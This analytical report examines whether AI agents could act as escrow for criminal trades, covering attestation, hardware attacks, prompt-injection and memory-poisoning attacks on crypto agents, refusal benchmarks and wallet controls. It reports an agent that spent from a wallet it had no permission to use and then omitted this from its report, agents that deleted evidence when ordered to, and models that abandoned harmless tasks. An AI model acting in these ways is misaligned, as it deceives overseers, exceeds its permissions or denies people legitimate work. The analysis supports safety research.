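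An illicit escrow service that had a person decide cases in which the models disagree would bring back the risks of a human guarantor. Without a person, it needs a fixed rule for those cases. If the rule is to refund the buyer, a dishonest buyer only has to create enough doubt to make the models disagree, and a dishonest seller can do the same if the rule is to pay the seller.

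## Whether criminals would have reason to trust an AI agent

Even if an AI agent is a competent judge, two traders would not use it as escrow unless they believed that it wouldn't steal their money, that nobody could persuade it to hand the money over, that it wouldn't expose them to the police, and that it would finish the job. Premise 4 is that criminals could have good reason to believe all of this. Premise 5 is that the agent would also be better than the guarantors they already have. Premise 5 sets a demanding standard on a forum like exploit.in, where Jeannot and colleagues found that trading through a guarantor is already the norm.

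### Theft by the agent and theft by its operator

An AI agent has no debts and nowhere to flee, so it lacks a human guarantor's reasons for an exit scam. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting agents trade on blockchains, notes that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and that termination is the only real consequence it faces for breaking a contract. Criminals would welcome a guarantor that can't be forced to testify. However, a human guarantor who cheats on a forum gives up a good income and risks revenge. Neither threat deters an agent, so its honesty depends entirely on how it was built.

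An agent can also have a use for money. Marino and Juels argue that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent with a harmless task may acquire some along the way. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a minor case from June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and get it running on a test network. The model needed tokens to pay the network's fees, but had no permission to spend any. It checked 362 wallet addresses, found one with enough tokens, spent them, and left this out of its final report. The tokens had almost no cash value, which was part of its reasoning for using them. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes another agent, ROME, which mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its own training without being told to.

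Neither agent was looking after other people's money, and an escrow agent that only has to give a verdict doesn't need funds. The delay in the OpenAI case is more worrying, because the company found out about the wallet three months later, while auditing old runs, and criminals would probably have nobody to audit their agent.

A more ordinary danger is the operator, who chose the model, wrote its instructions, runs the server and may also hold the keys. An agent could apply the same rules to every trader, but only if its operator wants it to. Traders therefore need a way to check what the operator is running, which attestation is meant to provide.

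### What attestation proves

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the checking works in a lawful system, which proves that an agent's answer went through a particular safety filter. The program containing the filter starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which computes a fingerprint of the program's code. When the program answers, the TEE signs a document containing that fingerprint and a second one, computed from the question and answer. The user checks that the signature traces back to the company behind the TEE, that the first fingerprint matches the published code, and that the second matches the answer received.

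In tests, the check caught all 210 attempts to cheat by changing the filter's code, the signed document or the answer. Running in the TEE made the system about a third slower. An escrow service with a similar check could show traders that the operator hadn't replaced the agent with a rigged one. A human guarantor can't offer similar proof, because nobody can inspect a person's intentions.

But a bad program can have a genuine attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE technology in AMD's server chips, says, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." In Jin and colleagues' system, the filter is public while the developer's agent stays secret. A dishonest escrow operator could use the same design to prove that a respectable filter was running, while hiding instructions to favour certain sellers. The operator could also test attempts against the public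 filter until one got through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety.

The language model may run outside the TEE. In the experiments, every request to a model went to an outside company, and the attestation covered only how the program made the request. Traders using such an escrow agent would know whose model gave the verdict, but they would have to trust that company with the verdict and the details of their crime.

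Someone also has to check the code. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgment of which filters are good. On a criminal forum, users would have to believe another member who claims to have read the code, and that member could be the operator under a different name.

### When the owner breaks the hardware

All of this assumes that the TEE works. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat it with less than $1,000 of equipment, in an attack within reach of hobbyists (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the equipment cost at around $170,000. The researchers extracted the keys behind Intel's attestations from machines whose status was fully up to date. With those keys, an owner can run any program without protection and still produce an attestation that looks genuine. An escrow operator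 could show traders an attestation for an honest agent while running a different one.

Newer chips and software updates haven't solved the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Chuang and colleagues' attack also worked against AMD's recent chips, and both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their TEEs are supposed to stop. Some older chips are weaker still. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors that extracts the secret behind the chip's attestation keys.

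A guarded data centre offers better protection, because a physical attacker has to reach the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which builds on TEEs, mentions armed guards and biometric locks at Google's sites. But it also explains that a standard attestation doesn't show who physically controls the machine, and that a government doesn't need to break in. US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each demanding records from a company and forbidding it to tell the customer. A small drug seller has little to fear from a power meant for national security cases, but police can use an ordinary warrant to get records from the same company.

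An escrow service for criminals therefore has no good place to keep its computer. If the computer is in a hidden basement, the operator can open it and steal from it. A commercial data centre makes it harder for the operator to reach the hardware, but the company that runs the data centre can reach it and will obey a court order.

Sharing the work among several operators makes theft less likely but leaks more likely. Suppose each of five operators has an independent 5% chance of being crooked, and it takes three of them to move the money. The chance that at least three are crooked is only about 0.1%. But if all five can read the evidence, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%. The Ritual employee's essay makes the same point without numbers and suggests splitting up the data so that no operator sees everything, which makes the system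 slower.

### Talking an agent out of the money

A thief who can't get the keys can try to persuade the agent to hand over the money. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and anyone could pay to send it a message to try to win the money. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* (2024), 195 people sent 482 messages, and the price of a message had reached $444.36 by the end. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that a player finally convinced Freysa to hand over about $47,000.

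Freysa had resisted 99.8% of the messages and still lost all its money. If every message has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 482 succeeds is about 62%. High message fees discourage repeated attempts, but an escrow agent can't charge an honest seller $444 to submit a photograph. Its job is also harder than Freysa's, because Freysa could have kept the money safe by refusing everyone, while an escrow agent has to pay somebody and decides whom to pay partly from what the traders tell it.

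Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building cryptocurrency agents, whose bots managed more than $25 million. The researchers got their own bot to send them real money by asking for it in a reply on X. The bot sent only 0.001 ether, or a few dollars, and a warning in its instructions was enough to stop this simple attack. False memories were harder to stop. Because ElizaOS kept a single memory for all its users, false records that the researchers planted through one chat service later redirected payments on another.

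They then ran more than 500 attack tests on agents built with four models. Against the strongest model, instructions hidden in outside data almost never worked, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Retraining may be a remedy. After the researchers retrained a smaller model to resist planted memories, the attack's success rate on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%.

The models in that study are old, and a small test suggests that newer ones are harder to fool. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku in charge of a wallet and set traps in six of ten tasks. Opus fell for one, proposing a deposit to a fraudulent service. Haiku proposed the same deposit and, by its own account, tried to go along with two other traps before a safety filter blocked it. Both agents knew they were working on a test system, which may have made them more careful.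 A fixed check outside the model rejected the fraudulent deposit in both cases.

People will put a lot of effort into trying to get money out of an AI agent, even for fairly small rewards. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest to do this with an AI bank agent, with a prize pool of $6,500. The contest drew 4,371 attempts, nearly all in one week. The researchers replayed the attempts on 14 models, with and without a fixed check between the model and the payment tool.

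A smart contract that can pay only the buyer or the seller would have stopped the winner of the Freysa game, who was neither, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest seller, who is a permitted recipient. The seller also has a legitimate reason to send the agent as much evidence and argument as it will accept.

If an agent remembers past deals, a trader could also use a small deal to mislead it about a later, larger one. An agent that starts every deal with an empty memory avoids this, but can't recognise someone who cheated last month. Con artists fool human guarantors too, but a human can remember a cheat, ask other forum members about a suspicious story, and refuse to read hundreds of messages.

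### Who learns about the deal

An AI agent can't reduce a prison sentence by informing on its clients, but more people may be able to read what the clients tell it. Traders who use a human guarantor mainly have to worry about one person and that person's devices, whereas an agent's operator, the owner of its server and the company that supplies its model might each have a copy of the evidence. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, from August 2026, reports that a former FBI supervisor allegedly asked ChatGPT about leaving the country, and remarks that it is unwise to ask such questions of an AI that keeps its conversations.

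The police might also be running the service. In June 2017, Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, a darknet drug market, and kept it open for about a month. During that month, American authorities closed AlphaBay, a larger rival, and many of its users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police collected around 10,000 buyers' addresses before they shut Hansa down. The FBI, with help from the Australian police, secretly controlled Anom, an encrypted phone service that criminals recommended to one another. The police collected about 27 million messages and arrested more than 800 people when they revealed the operation in June 2021.

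Police could run an escrow agent that charges very little, rules fairly and never steals a deposit, because they don't need to make a profit. A careful criminal would therefore have reason to suspect a police operation behind any unknown escrow service that is cheap, competent and honest. A human guarantor with a long record is somewhat more reassuring, but police can also take over an established service, as they did with the darknet market Hansa.

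A takeover would be harder to notice with an AI agent than with a human guarantor. People who have dealt with a guarantor for years may spot a change in writing style or an odd decision. Most former members of XSS seem to have kept away when the forum reopened under new management. If the police seize an agent's server and leave it running, the same model will keep answering as before.

Attestation could help by showing that the program doesn't send copies of the evidence to anyone else. But Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake TEE, though they don't say this has happened. In an ordinary drug case, the police would have little need for a chip maker's help, since they could own the machine and use the $1,000 attack.

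### An accomplice that may back out

A language model may find out halfway through a deal that it is illegal, whereas human guarantors usually know from the start. Suppose an agent agrees to release a buyer's $100 to the seller when a parcel arrives in good condition. The seller ships the parcel, and the buyer complains about the quality and sends the agent a photograph of cannabis. If the agent then refuses to continue and the contract refunds the buyer after a deadline, the seller loses both the drugs and the payment. A dishonest buyer could cause this deliberately by telling the agent what was in the parcel.

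Models already abandon some lawful tasks. One trap in *Proof-Gated Signing* was a false demand for a fee during a token exchange. Opus completed the exchange without paying the fee, but Haiku declined the whole task. Haiku's refusal was a fairly safe response to attempted fraud, but it left the client without the exchange. A trader who has already shipped the goods could lose much more from a refusal like this.

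According to the OpenAI report that Grigera Naón quotes, the model in the wallet incident used its own view of what was harmless to justify spending money, instead of getting the owner's consent. A model that recognised a drug deal might use its own view of harm to justify freezing the money.

The agent can freeze the money simply by doing nothing. To report the traders, it would need a way to contact the police, and a simple escrow agent might have only a payment tool. But whatever tools the agent has, the company that supplies the model may be able to see the conversation, and could close the operator's account or pass on the records. The company could also update the model during a two-week deal, so that one model accepts the job and another judges the delivery.

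Human guarantors also back out when they get frightened or the police arrest them. But traders can ask a guarantor in advance which deals are acceptable, and a guarantor who regularly abandoned clients would soon have none. A model's advance answer is less reliable, because its later decision may depend on evidence that nobody has sent yet.

For the seller, a refusal to pay after delivery is as bad as a false rejection. In the earlier example of a $100 job that cost the seller $60, the agent wrongly rejected 10% of completed jobs and accepted 10% of forgeries. Honest work earned $30 on average, and forgeries that cost nothing to make earned $10. If the agent also refuses to pay for another 15% of completed jobs because it recognises the crime, honest work earns only $15. If it refuses more than 20%, forging becomes more profitable, assuming that forged evidence doesn't also cause refusals.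 A model may well be more likely to refuse when it sees real evidence of a crime than when it sees a vague fake, so refusals could hurt the sellers who did what they promised.

### What changes in the buyer's sums

In the earlier numerical model, a buyer paid $100 for goods worth $150. The human guarantor charged $5 and had a 5% chance of stealing the money, which left the buyer with an average gain of $37.50 before any cost of exposure. The table compares this with several versions of an AI agent that charges 50 cents. The agent's theft risk includes the chance that a cheat persuades it to hand over the money, and its cost of exposure is the amount it adds to the human guarantor's.

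| Who holds the money | Theft risk | Fee | Added cost of exposure | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guarantor | 5% | $5.00 | $0 | $37.50 |
| Agent that works as advertised | 1% | $0.50 | $0 | $48.00 |
| Agent whose operator is as tempted as a human guarantor | 5% | $0.50 | $0 | $42.00 |
| Agent that is easy to fool | 10% | $0.50 | $0 | $34.50 |
| Agent that works but might belong to the police | 1% | $0.50 | $25 | $23.00 |

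The last row assumes a 1 in 500 chance that the police run the agent, a 1 in 4 chance that they catch the buyer if they do, and a buyer who would pay $50,000 to avoid being caught. These figures are invented, but they show which risks matter most. Because its fee is low, the agent would match the human guarantor even with a theft risk of 8%, but a much smaller risk of getting caught would remove its advantage. The best version of the agent is worth $10.50 more than the human guarantor, and an extra 1 in 4,800 chance of getting caught would cancel that out.

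Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for people who have little to fear from the police. For a cannabis buyer who would pay only $500 to avoid getting caught, the expected loss from the possibility that police run the agent is 25 cents, instead of $25. Premise 5 is harder to defend. An agent probably lowers the fee and may lower the risk of theft, but it adds the risk of a refusal halfway through and could easily increase exposure. People who already have a guarantor they trust would take on those new risks to save a few dollars.

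The low fee also makes theft more tempting, because it depends on many deals sharing one server. Jin and colleagues' TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $65 for two weeks. Split among 129 deals, that is 50 cents each, before any charge for the model. But 129 deals of $100 put $12,900 in one place, more than enough to justify buying $1,000 of equipment to break into the machine. An agent with only one or two deals would hardly be worth robbing, but its server alone would cost more than $30 a deal.

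An operator could try to win trust by running the agent honestly for a year or two. That would be better evidence than an attestation most users can't check, but it wouldn't rule out a later theft. The darknet market Evolution had a good reputation before its administrators stole $34 million.

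## Refusal by the model

Premise 6 is that the available controls would not stop an AI escrow service. One of those controls is refusal by the language model acting as escrow agent. The model refuses when it declines to accept a deal, judge the evidence or release the money because the deal is illegal or seriously harmful. Withholding payment because the work was bad does not count as refusal.

### Three chances to refuse

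Refusing does the least harm before the agent accepts the deal, when nobody has paid or shipped anything. In a good refusal, the agent tells both sides that it won't act for them and takes no money. If it has misjudged a lawful deal, the traders lose a few minutes and can explain themselves or go elsewhere, so the agent can be fairly cautious. But it also has the least information at this stage. The terms may specify only that the seller gets $100 when a parcel arrives.

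The agent may learn much more about the deal when it judges the evidence, for example from a photograph of the parcel's contents. By then the buyer has paid and the seller may have done the work. A good refusal at that stage avoids ruling for either side. Rejecting the seller's work would favor the buyer, because under a contract like ERC-8183 it sends the money back to them.

The refusal also must not reveal the answer. If a model replies that an article does describe the vandalism but that it won't help pay for it, whoever runs the contract has the answer they wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a similar slip in a test about elections. A user kept asking for a list of supporters with fabricated identities, and the model kept declining but described how someone could put such a list together.

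The agent's last chance to refuse comes just before it releases the money. A good refusal here means not signing the payment, which usually couldn't be reversed, and leaving the funds where they are until someone has reviewed the case. In some designs, a smart contract pays as soon as it receives the agent's verdict, so the agent has to refuse before giving one.

### Money the agent already holds

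An agent that refuses after the buyer has paid still has to do something with the money, and every option can be wrong.

A refund works well if the crime hasn't happened yet. Someone who paid $5,000 for an arson gets the money back, and the arsonist no longer has a reason to light the fire. The UK Supreme Court similarly allowed Mr Patel to recover money he had paid for insider bets that were never placed. After the fire, a refund would mean the buyer got the arson without paying for it, while paying the seller would reward the arsonist.

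If the agent holds the money, neither the buyer nor the seller gets it, but the agent can't hold it forever. If the operator eventually keeps the money, the operator profits whenever the agent finds a crime, and could instruct it to find one in every deal. Traders would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary exit scam.

Reporting the deal to the police could save a victim, but a report is hard to take back. A translator whom the police investigate because a model misread a document has a much more serious complaint than one whose $100 payment arrives a week late.

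In a lawful service, the agent should probably stop by default, leave the money where it is, save the evidence and pass the case to a named person. That person can decide whether to refund the buyer or contact the police, and a court can settle who owns the money if the traders disagree. If the evidence suggests someone is in immediate danger, the agent should alert a person at once instead of adding the case to a queue. The service should tell customers all this before they pay. A service built for criminals would have nobody suitable to pass the case to, so the outcome would depend on the default its programmer chose.

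There is some evidence on what models do when nobody has set such a rule. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to see the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote to a colleague about being stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages.

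Each model faced the scenario ten times. The models deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. They only refused in 39 runs, and tried to get help in just 16, including all ten GPT 5.2 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time but never tried to get help. Models from Mistral and xAI, along with the older GPT 4.1, deleted the evidence in all ten runs.

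Rivasseau tested a single scenario with heavy pressure to obey, in January 2026, on models that developers have since replaced. No money was at stake, and some of the models may have detected that it was a test. Even so, the models differed enough that an operator who let the model decide whether to refuse would in effect be making that decision by choosing a supplier.

### What the model can see

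A model can refuse only if it can detect that something is wrong. In the red balloon example, a model given only the question, and not the contract behind it, would have no reason to refuse.

A person can also help with a crime without knowing the facts that make it criminal. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, that person may not be guilty, and the law treats the planner as the main offender. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains the doctrine in discussing AI agents that split a crime into harmless-looking errands for human workers. In the balloon contract the roles are reversed, and the model runs the errand.

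Allen and colleagues propose that an oracle using a language model require the code of the contract behind each request. The model would read the code with the question, work out what its answer would trigger, and decline if the risk of abuse looked high. In the balloon case, the code would show that a "yes" pays whoever submitted the right words before the vandalism. Lawful users would lose little privacy on a public blockchain, where anyone can already inspect the contract.

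Allen and colleagues expect this safeguard to miss some crimes and block some lawful contracts. It will miss crimes partly because code shows what triggers a payment but not why the parties want it. A contract that releases $100 when a carrier confirms delivery looks the same whether the parcel contains a camera or cannabis. The oracle could also require the written agreement, but criminals are unlikely to supply an honest one.

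Refusals of lawful requests may be the bigger practical problem, because lawful requests are presumably far more common. Suppose an oracle handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 serve a crime. If the model refuses 90% of the criminal requests and 2% of the lawful ones, it refuses 90 criminal requests and 1,998 lawful ones, or about 22 lawful requests for every criminal one. That might be acceptable if refused customers can ask a person to review the decision, but it would do serious harm if every refusal froze someone's money or produced a police report.

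Even a model that has all the facts may not connect them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which no single page looked dangerous. In one, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and another records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Every task also had a harmless version, which in this case had a cooler tub.

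General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22%. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but they also left many harmless tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings but completed only 78.4% of the harmless ones.

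These tasks involve accidents waiting to happen, not customers with criminal plans, so the percentages don't carry over to escrow. Three of the more detailed findings probably do:

- **Where the warning appears matters.** One DeepSeek model, with its extended reasoning switched off, made the harmful booking in 7.6% of runs when the warning was in the user's instruction and in 58.3% when the same sentence was in an email on the screen. An oracle that attaches a contract as background material may therefore get less caution from the model than one that puts the danger in the instruction.
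- **Models judge better than they act.** When the researchers showed reasoning models all the pages and asked whether to proceed or stop, the models chose to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. While doing the work, the same models still completed 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks.
- **A last-minute question helps only a little.** Asking a model just before the final click whether it should go ahead reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points. By then, the models mostly took no account of facts they had read in an earlier email.

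An escrow deal can last two weeks, so the agent might receive an incriminating photograph on the third day and make the payment on the fourteenth. These results suggest that a lawful service should have a model review the whole file before transferring any money, and should ask it separately whether the deal is lawful and whether the seller performed.

### Lawful deals that look criminal

Some lawful deals have almost the same structure as crimes, so a model can't separate them by looking for suspicious words.

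| Lawful deal | Criminal deal that resembles it | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays a researcher who finds a flaw in its software | Someone pays for a way into another company's systems | Whether the owner agreed |
| A family offers a reward for news of a missing relative | A stalker pays to find someone who has moved away | Who is asking, and whether the person wants contact |
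| A life insurer pays out after a death | Someone puts a bounty on a person's life | Whether the payee may profit from causing the death |
| A licensed shop sells cannabis to an adult in Canada | A dealer makes the same sale in France | Where the buyer and seller are |
| A newspaper pays for documents that reveal wrongdoing | A competitor pays for trade secrets | Who gets the documents, and what they show |

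The bug bounty (the payment for finding a software flaw) is the easiest case, because the permission can be public. An agent can look for the company's published rules and check that the money comes from the company. It shouldn't rely on a customer's claim to have permission. Trusting such claims is a weakness in current models, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

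A life insurance policy written in code looks like a murder contract because it pays when a named person dies. But a policy normally names its beneficiary from the start, while a public bounty pays anyone who can prove responsibility for the death. Insurers also generally refuse to pay a beneficiary who killed the insured person, and a model could check for that exclusion. These differences aren't conclusive, because a private murder contract could also name its payee. An agent might reasonably accept life insurance contracts only from licensed insurers.

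A contract that offers a reward for information about a missing person is harder to judge. A stalker can write the same notice as a worried family, and the agent has no good way to check the story behind it. A good agent would send the information to the police or a missing persons charity instead of to the customer. This would keep it from a stalker while doing little harm to a family with nothing to hide.

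Whether the agent should refuse a cannabis sale depends on which country's law applies. Research on illegal requests mostly starts from one legal system. *LJ-Bench* (2026) sorts questions about crime in the United States into 76 classes of illegal activity, though users can adapt them to other jurisdictions. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) draws on Chinese criminal law. The safest rule for an escrow agent is to accept a sale only if it is legal for both the buyer and the seller. To apply this rule, the agent has to find out where they are, which even many lawful customers would prefer not to reveal.

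A cautious rule does the most damage when it blocks a leak to a journalist. Refusing every deal in confidential documents would protect trade secrets, but it would also protect companies that are hiding something. Such deals are rare because most sources don't ask for money. It also matters whom the leak exposes. One of the criminal contracts that Allen and colleagues describe pays for a whistleblower's identity, with a model judging whether the stolen documents prove it. A model that was permissive toward leaks in general would be permissive toward that one too. Reasonable people disagree about some paid leaks, and an AI that moves money on its own is poorly placed to settle the disagreement, so this case, too, should go to a person before the AI accepts any payment.

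### What existing tests measure

The best-known early test of agents and crime is AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks to carry out with tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge model gives each run a harm score from 0 to 1, based on how much of the task the agent completed, and separately records whether the agent refused.

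A refusal counts at any point in the run, even after the agent has used its tools. This would be a serious flaw in a test of an escrow agent, since an agent that paid an arsonist and then refused to continue would count as having refused. The harm score should catch some of these cases. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports more useful figures from the same benchmark: how often the agent refuses harmful tasks, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how much harm it does when it doesn't refuse.

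An agent may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the crime. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that object to the harm from those that say they lack the necessary tools. When eight models answered in ordinary conversation, a judge classified 75% to 100% of their replies as refusals, counting both kinds. An agent that declines to pay for a burglary because it has no wallet may well pay once it has one.

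In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests of its own model, Mythos 5.1, without the safeguards added for public use. The model received 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, ten times each and refused 90.3% of the time. It completed 98.4% of a matching set of permitted requests, many of which sounded suspicious. These rates are close to the invented ones in the oracle example, although most of an oracle's lawful requests would sound much less suspicious than those in Anthropic's test.

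When the model could operate a computer, it refused 96 of 112 harmful tasks (85.7%). Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8%. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services, so they didn't measure whether the model would hold or pay out criminals' money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate evaluation for agents, called "Agentic Safe Completions".

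Small open models are much worse at refusing. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used GPT-4o to score seven such models' replies to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, 74.5% of replies counted as harmful with a threshold of 3, and 59.5% with a threshold of 4. Most of that drop came from two small Llama models, whose replies were often borderline. Four of the others, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, stayed between 59% and 77% under the stricter threshold. These models are fairly old and weak, but anyone can still run them.

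Several benchmarks come closer to illicit deals, though none involves an escrow agent. *FinSafetyBench* turns court judgments and other real cases into harmful instructions covering 11 types of financial crime, including bribery and insider trading. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) describes a financial benchmark that tests whether a model rejects a malicious instruction immediately and whether it keeps refusing when another AI pressures it over a long conversation. The second test resembles a dispute in which a trader keeps arguing. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives agents innocent requests that they can carry out either legally or illegally under EU law, in areas such as data protection.

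*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) states that most safety benchmarks test either whether agents refuse openly harmful instructions or whether they follow procedures in complex tasks. An escrow agent for criminals could pass both kinds, because its instructions might contain nothing harmful and it would be following its procedure when it released payment for a crime.

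### A test of the escrow role

No published benchmark appears to have a model hold money for two parties and then show it that their deal is illegal. Such a test wouldn't be hard to build, and much of the design could come from Zhou and colleagues' work.

Each deal would have a criminal version and a lawful version that differed in one fact. A payment for access to a computer system, for example, would come with or without the owner's permission. That fact would appear in the original terms, in the evidence, or after the verdict but before payment. The agent would control a wallet of worthless test tokens. It would see only the question it had to answer, the question and the contract's code, or both of these and the traders' messages. With 100 pairs of deals, each model would need 100 × 2 × 3 × 3, or 1,800, runs. If a model refused 90% of the criminal deals in one of the nine combinations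 of timing and context, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

The wallet's records would show whether the agent paid, refunded or held the money, so another AI wouldn't have to interpret what the agent said. The agent would also need a way to contact its operator and a simulated police address, so the test could show whether it would report a crime. A refusal after payment would count as a failure.

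The designers would have to decide in advance what the agent should do with the money in each case. They could ask several people to judge the deals independently and set aside any on which the judges disagreed, which would probably include some of the leaks. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with a sample of 36 of their hazards, and both people they asked said they wouldn't carry out any of the harmful versions.

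The lawful counterparts matter as much as the criminal deals, because an agent that refused every deal would get a perfect score on the criminal half and be useless as escrow. An agent that froze the money in a fifth of lawful deals would be little better. Claude Opus 5.5 abandoned roughly that share of harmless bookings.

### Models that anyone can run

A refusal stops only the people who depend on a model that refuses. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the model's training and any filters around it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run privately. Its developer can train it before release to refuse to help with crimes, but anyone who downloads it can change it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

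Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with less of the training that leads them to refuse, to measure what they can do. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 at running a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic doesn't release these versions, and an open model may be less capable, but escrow doesn't need the best model. In the earlier example of a $100 job, a judge that was right 83% of the time was accurate enough to keep a seller honest as long as doing the job cost the seller no more than $66.

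Some open models may need no changes, since those in *Before Retrieval Begins* often complied with harmful requests without any. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B behaved better when the user stated the danger, making the harmful booking in 5% of runs with reasoning and 22% without. Its developer's safety training evidently has some effect, but the person running the model can remove that effect.

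The same problem limits the proposal for oracles that require access to the contract. Allen and colleagues warn that someone could set up a rogue oracle service without the safety checks. If that service were also trustworthy and hard to shut down, criminals could use it instead, and their contracts would bypass the other oracles' checks.

A rogue service running an altered model on a stranger's server would still have to earn trust, while an ordinary assistant from a large company already has a reputation. Small-time traders could ask the ordinary assistant to settle a deal today, and if it refuses, many of them will probably not look for a rogue service.

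Refusal is therefore most useful for keeping lawful escrow services from facilitating crimes by accident, and for stopping people who wouldn't go to much trouble to get around it. It does much less against a determined operator with an open-weight model, but it pushes the business toward such operators, who know what they are running, may be able to steal the deposits, and can go to prison. Traders who wanted an AI to avoid trusting a criminal with their money would then have to trust one anyway.

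## Controls on wallets and payment assets

An operator can replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't, but the money still has to sit in a wallet, usually as a stablecoin, and somebody will eventually want to spend it. A wallet company, stablecoin issuer or exchange may therefore be able to stop the payment.

### Limits on the agent's wallet

The operator can limit how much the agent spends from its wallet and whom it pays. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, also provides wallets for AI agents. Its documentation gives example limits of $100 per payment, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. The operator can also give the wallet a list of approved or blocked recipients. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes similar caps, which the wallet enforces before each transaction.

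In the earlier example, a server handled 129 deals of $100 in two weeks, and a thief who fooled the agent could take up to $12,900. Under Circle's example limits, the thief could take only $500 on the first day, which gives the operator time to notice. But those limits would also let the agent settle only five deals a day, and the server averaged about nine. The operator would have to raise the limits, which would put more money at risk.

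A list of approved recipients suits escrow better, since every payment should go to the buyer or the seller. The list, like a smart contract that can pay only those two, stops outsiders from taking the money but doesn't stop a dishonest seller.

The operator can also have payments checked before they become final. With co-signature, the wallet pays only after a second person or program has signed. With a delay, the wallet announces the payment and waits, perhaps for a day, so that someone can cancel it. The agent can also ask a person for approval. Two minutes of that person's time at $15 an hour costs 50 cents, which would double the agent's fee in the earlier example but leave it far below the human guarantor's $5. In two minutes, a person could notice a payment to a stranger but probably not detect a good forgery. Marino and Juels also worry that agents could deceive people into approving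 payments without checking them properly.

All of these limits protect the operator from the agent. They don't protect the public when the operator is a criminal, because the operator sets the caps, chooses the second signer and approves the payments. Circle emails a code to confirm any change in the limits. This can stop an agent without access to the inbox from changing them, but the operator can enter the code. A drug dealer running an escrow service might even welcome a $500 cap, because it makes the clients' money safer and the service more attractive.

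### Checks by the wallet company

Wallet companies also run their own checks. Coinbase automatically screens every transfer against the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It blocks any match, and any other transaction it considers high-risk, before the payment reaches the blockchain. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes similar sanctions screening.

A company can block payments without being able to take the money. Circle's wallets need two key shares to make a payment, and Circle says it can't move funds without the customer's authorisation. Coinbase calls its product a self-custody wallet, and The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* describes it as non-custodial, although the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. Whatever the wallet is called, Coinbase's control comes from the payments passing through its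 systems.

Sanctions screening is good at stopping payments to people the authorities have already identified, but a cannabis seller with no record won't match a list. A company that checks identity, by asking for a name and some proof of it, learns who the customer is but not what a payment is for. Both checks produce records that the police can ask for, so criminals have good reason to avoid a wallet that requires these checks.

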